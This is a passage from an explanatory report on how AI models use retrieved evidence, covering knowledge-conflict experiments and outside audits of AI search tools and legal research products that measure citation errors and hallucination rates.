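With identical search results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Weaker models also opened fewer pages, so this comparison alone doesn't show that skipping the page caused the errors. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence, the team asked three models to check 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and counted how many each accepted.

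| Evidence supplied | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the right page in the prompt almost eliminated the error in two of the models. But Qwen3 8B accepted 16 outdated claims when it had search results, compared with one when it had no evidence. The search snippets are a likely cause of the increase, because they included the former club for 33 of the 47 athletes in the main sports test. Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures.

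Links help a careful reader catch some of these errors. When models gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for sources, 27 of 33 relevant citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 when the answer was current. However, a link would not have helped in the PayPal case, because the old article agreed with the wrong answer.

### When the document contradicts the model's memory

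In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied such conflicts by asking six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document that was either correct or deliberately altered. The table gives results for four models. Where the two figures for a correct memory add up to less than 100%, the model gave a third answer in the remaining cases.

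| Model | Followed the document when only it was right | Followed the document when only memory was right | Kept its own answer when only memory was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |

All four usually accepted a correction, but GPT-4o also gave up a right answer for a wrong one about 61% of the time. It was less likely to adopt a large error. From memory, it gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation; the reference answer was 30. It switched to 30 when the document said 30 and to 45 when an altered document said 45, but it went back to 20 when the document said 300. Models also followed documents more readily when they had given their own answers a low probability. A model would therefore probably repeat what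 an article says about a long-tail fact such as AFP's profit, even if the figure is a plausible misprint.

How much this matters depends on how often the source is right. If the document is right in half of all conflicts, these figures imply that Claude Opus answers correctly 74% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. If the document is right in 99% of conflicts, both are correct about 90% of the time. A developer who retrieves only from a carefully edited, up-to-date source therefore gains little from a model that resists documents, but that resistance is much more valuable on the open web.

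The models in ClashEval are old, but Walters and colleagues found related failures in more recent ones. Their prompts included a player's current Wikipedia page but also listed the player's former club among several other facts. They then measured how strongly each layer of the network favoured each club. When Qwen3 8B answered incorrectly, some of the upper layers favoured the current club, but the last layers favoured the former one. The page had influenced the model without determining its answer. Because the prompt itself named the former club, the experiment does not show how much of the error came from memory.

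In another test, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements. Repeating the full question after each page a model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures.

### Errors that retrieval removes, reduces and adds

If the search finds the right article, retrieval removes errors that occur because a fact is too recent, too rare in the training text or missing from it. It should also prevent errors on reversed questions, since models can reverse a sentence in their input.

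Retrieval reduces guessing and confusion between similar facts, but a model can still take the wrong figure from the right page. Retrieval also adds errors when the model answers from an old snippet where it would otherwise have been cautious, follows an altered document over a fact it had remembered correctly, or guesses because an article is relevant but incomplete.

Mistakes in the source can do more damage in retrieval than in training, where correct copies of a sentence can outweigh one with a misprinted figure. If a search returns only the misprinted copy, the wrong figure may be the only one the model receives.

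### Training a model to rely on evidence

If memory interferes with reading, a developer could try to train a model that remembers less. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept numbers and dates. With these replacements, AFP's article would still include the 1.1 million euros an organisation made in 2023, but not the organisation's name. When someone asks a question, software makes the same replacements in the question and the retrieved text, then restores the names in the answer.

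The team trained a matching set of ordinary models on the unaltered text. The table compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 10 billion tokens and then fine-tuned for each test. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are standard sets of factual questions.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions from memory (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
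| Natural Questions, with retrieved text | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| – abstentions | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved text | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| – abstentions | 10% | 17% |

The model trained without names memorized almost nothing but used retrieved text better than the ordinary model did. Its advantage was larger when the search missed the right passage (62.7 against 54.3 on a combined measure of accuracy) than when the search found it (89.4 against 86.1). When searching was optional, it searched on 56% of the questions in Natural Questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and gave fewer unsupported answers.

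These results are promising, but the models were very small. The largest had three billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens, so the method might work less well for a commercial chatbot. Placeholders may also make the questions easier by marking the possible answers in the text, although Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied how they used placeholders at question time.

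The method generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, and it would do the same with "AFP" and "Agence France-Presse". If a question uses one name and the article uses only the other, the model has no way to match them.

### How much a model still needs to know

One view is that retrieval makes memorised facts unimportant. A developer can correct or update an archive without retraining the model, users can check the source, and the publisher can withdraw its text when the contract ends. The FACTS results support this view. Scores for 15 models ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% on the memory test but only from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on the memory test, about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test. In Cohen's experiments, suppressing memory improved the use of evidence.

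The opposing view is that a model needs its own knowledge to search well, judge sources and combine them. In the FACTS suite, Gemini 3 Pro had the best memory and search scores, and it used fewer searches per question than most of the other models. According to *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of search agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the agents' own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. A model that can guess the answer can search for it directly. On BrowseComp, where such guesses often work, the 11 models tested scored between 51.4% and 77.3%. On LiveBrowseComp's newer and more obscure questions, none exceeded 43.2%, although people found the two sets about equally difficult.

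Relying on memory also causes problems when agents search. *LiveBrowseComp* found that six models solved an average of 26.1% of questions from memory without searching, but only 6.2% when they searched after every document supporting the right answer had been removed. Some of this drop could be appropriate caution, since a model should hesitate to give an answer it can find no evidence for. But in a related test, when supporting evidence appeared, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The paper therefore treats reliance on memory as a weakness in how agents search, not as proof that they could not search without it.

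A model's stored knowledge helps more clearly with judging and combining sources. GPT-4o could reject a dose of 300 milligrams only because it had learned roughly what a normal dose is. In Joren's study, when the retrieved text lacked a needed fact, models sometimes supplied it from memory and answered correctly.

The two views are partly about different kinds of knowledge. To answer a question about AFP's profit, a model needs to know that AFP is Agence France-Presse, that profit is not revenue and that a figure for 2022 does not answer a question about 2023. It doesn't need to have memorised the figure. A model can learn the general facts from many texts, including free ones, but the profit itself may appear in only a few articles. A developer who wants the specific figures in a news archive will usually get more from permission to retrieve the articles than from permission to train on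 them.

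## Audits of products that draw on licensed or curated sources

Outside auditors have tested how well AI search tools, chatbots and legal research services find, read and cite their sources. In February 2025, eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of requests to identify a news article, and a licensing deal did not guarantee better results. In 2024, legal research tools that search professionally edited collections gave false or unsupported answers to between a sixth and a third of test questions.

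Companies have since replaced most of the models behind these products, so the percentages are a poor guide to how chatbots perform in late 2026. The audits also show at which step the errors arose, and those findings will probably stay useful for longer.

### Matching an excerpt to its article

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the Columbia Journalism Review published in March 2025. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They then gave each excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

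The tools tested were ChatGPT Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek Search, the free and paid versions of the AI search engine Perplexity, and two versions of xAI's chatbot Grok. Perplexity's free version had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the cheaper versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

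The researchers checked each publisher's robots.txt file to see which crawlers it allowed. Permission to crawl was a poor predictor of correct answers. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, and ten allowed Gemini's, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which blocked its crawler and had no deal with the company. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text quoted or copied elsewhere.

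When a publisher allowed the crawler and the tool still named the wrong article, the tool's search had probably failed, since Google could find the same text. The tool then made the failure worse by guessing. The researchers could not tell whether the search failed because the article was missing from the tool's index or because the tool had turned the excerpt into a bad query.

Some errors arose at the citation step. Grok often named the right article but gave a made-up URL, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to an error page. This matters because many readers don't follow the links. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who get news from chatbots. Participants said they scanned the citations for familiar names such as CNN and took those names as a sign that the answer was reliable, often without clicking.

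A smaller test in November 2024 covered only ChatGPT. CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that 153 of the 200 answers were partly or entirely wrong, and only seven indicated any difficulty. The New York Times blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and for an excerpt from a Times article about an endangered whale species, ChatGPT cited a website that had copied the whole article without credit.

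OpenAI called the 2024 test "atypical" and said misattribution was hard to address without the data, which the Tow Center had not shared before publication. The company has a point, since few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask where it came from. A tool could fail this test and still answer a question about AFP's profit correctly. But a product that advertises links to its sources should be able to match a passage to its page, or at least indicate when it can't. OpenAI did not address the specific findings of the 2025 test in its reply. It said it had worked with partners to improve citations and would keep improving its search results.

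### Did partners fare better?

Time magazine had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the eight tools identified most accurately in 2025, but no tool from either company identified all ten Time excerpts. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version cited copies on other sites for three of ten excerpts, and its free version cited an unofficial copy for one. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT frequently miscited the New York Post and The Atlantic, both of which had deals with OpenAI and allowed all of its crawlers.

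Ten excerpts are too few to rank individual publishers. In 2025, ChatGPT identified roughly a third of the 200 articles. If every excerpt had that same chance of being identified, a publisher would have about a 10% chance of scoring one or zero out of ten, so about two of the 20 publishers would do that badly by luck. The Chronicle's score proves that a deal did not ensure correct identification, but not that the deal made no difference. Time's good result is equally ambiguous, because a famous magazine may be easier to find with or without a deal.

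A fairer comparison would be between each AI company's partners as a group and publishers that allow its crawler but have no deal. CJR gives individual cases but no overall rate for partners. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to present partners' content accurately but had not committed to doing so every time.

There is better evidence that publishers with licensing deals appear more often in AI answers. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published an analysis of the sources four AI tools cite when answering news questions. *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed* reports that the Guardian, which signed a deal with OpenAI in February 2025, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4% and the BBC in none, according to IPPR's *Revealed*. City AM's *BBC left out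 of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports OpenAI's reply that it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content.

Google's Gemini also cited the Guardian more than any other newspaper, so the Guardian's deal with OpenAI can't fully explain its prominence. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that Perplexity widely cited the BBC even though the BBC blocked Perplexity's crawlers.

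Products from the same developer can also differ in the sources they use. The Decoder describes research by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues in which ChatGPT's website featured Welt and Bild, two titles owned by OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, while OpenAI's API relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites. Auditors may therefore learn little about one version by testing the other.

The largest count comes from two software vendors, OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which analysed 129 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, cited pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for publishers without one. But OpenAI's partners also received 46% more citations per cited page across all seven AI search platforms in the study, including ChatGPT. The similar figures suggest that much of the advantage comes from being a prominent publisher,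 the kind OpenAI is most likely to sign. None of these citation counts measured whether the answers were correct.

### Journalists check the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, checked how AI assistants answered questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists at the broadcasters then judged 2,709 answers. They knew the reporting well, but they were also judging how other companies' products treated their employers' work.

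The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. They included missing links, false claims about where information came from, and links to pages that did not support the statement. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%.

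| Assistant (May–June 2025) | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's results were much worse than the other three assistants' because its sourcing was much less likely to give readers a way to check the facts. Its accuracy was similar to theirs, and all four had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers.

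The rate also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. The death toll kept changing, so articles from different days gave different figures.

The journalists' notes make it possible to guess which step failed in particular answers.

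| Answer | What the journalists found | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information on why people hate Tesla | RTP had published articles on the subject | Access or search |
| Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford | The cited BBC article was from 2006 | Search, then reading |
| ChatGPT quoted President Zelensky as calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | The cited article attributed the words to a Ukrainian minister | Reading |
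| Gemini quoted a Radio France programme about Elon Musk | The link led to a Telegraph video with none of the quoted material | Citation |

The Radio France programme was also satire, but Gemini presented it as news, so the answer would have been misleading even with a correct link.

Errors in reading the source were common even in direct quotations, which a model only has to copy. Of 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant error in the quotation. The BBC had quoted a trade union leader as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity cited the right article but changed her words to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. A licence to display the article would not have prevented this. A developer with access to the full text could catch such errors by using software to compare every quotation with the cited page.

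The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. In one case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, but told the user that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

### Evidence of improvement

The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over about six months. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with its share of problems falling from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

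The BBC judged 362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one. With samples of this size, chance could explain the fall in accuracy problems but probably not the fall in the overall figure. The BBC also switched from paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones and changed some questions and definitions, so the comparison shows the direction of change more reliably than its size.

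When the EBU called for rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the October 2025 finding that 45% of answers had significant problems. By then, companies had replaced the models that the broadcasters tested.

A test from August 2026 had more encouraging results. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test measured resistance to known falsehoods, not accuracy in reporting licensed articles, so it cannot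 show how far the 45% has fallen. It does suggest that chatbots had become better at judging what they retrieve, and that results for one type of AI product do not carry over to another.

### Legal research on a curated collection

News audits can rarely rule out lack of access as the cause of an error. Access is much less of a problem for LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have built AI research tools on their own large databases of court decisions and legislation. Both companies advertised these tools as a remedy for invented cases, which had already led a court to penalise a New York lawyer who relied on ChatGPT. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its Westlaw tool.

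Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that promise with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Legal experts marked every answer by hand. Another expert independently marked a sample of 48 answers and reached the same verdict in 85% of cases.

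Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of test questions, and Westlaw on 33%. OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval from a curated collection helped, but the rates were still far above the "nearly zero" that Thomson Reuters had advertised. The questions were deliberately difficult, so rates in everyday use could be lower. Some concerned points on which courts disagree or the law had recently changed, and others contained a false premise.

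Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at similar rates, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only 19%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62%, often because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and not the law. When incomplete answers are excluded, it hallucinated in nearly half of its answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI's small, carefully edited collection made it decline more questions but did not make its remaining answers more reliable.

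One of Lexis+ AI's errors shows how an answer can be wrong even when the search succeeds. The tool stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and it cited *Byrd v. State*. That decision is real and describes the law as background to the dispute, but in it the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. The tool had found and linked to a relevant case, yet it told the user the opposite of what the court had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would not have noticed the error.

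Because the products list the documents they retrieve, Magesh and colleagues could often work out what had contributed to a hallucination. The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause (share of hallucinated answers, 2024) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
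| The source did not apply, for example because a later court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by each product's hallucination rate shows that poor search contributed to a false answer on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Errors of reading or reasoning contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw, so they account for most of the gap between the two products' hallucination rates. Length may be part of the reason, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, which gave Westlaw more opportunities to make a mistake.

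Like a news archive, a legal database contains statements that are no longer true, such as rules from overruled decisions. Ask Practical Law AI told a user that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed that change, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. A medical tool that searches licensed journals would have a similar problem with outdated treatment guidelines.

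Westlaw marks overruled decisions with a red flag, but this may have made some errors harder to find. In several answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the answer and left out any with a red flag. If so, users had no citation to check for the statements most likely to be false.

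The researchers had to infer this from the answers because outsiders can't see how the products work. The list of retrieved documents does not show which passages reached the model. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline by citing a case about the tax court, the researchers could not tell whether the model had failed to use the key information or had never received it. They also noticed that answers, particularly from Lexis+ AI, changed during the study.

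LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026) advised caution with the study because it appears to describe older versions of the products. That is a good reason not to quote 17% or 33% as a current error rate, but it is not evidence that the current rate is close to zero. A law firm could estimate the current rate by asking the current version questions whose answers its lawyers already know, then checking whether each cited decision supports the answer and is still good law.
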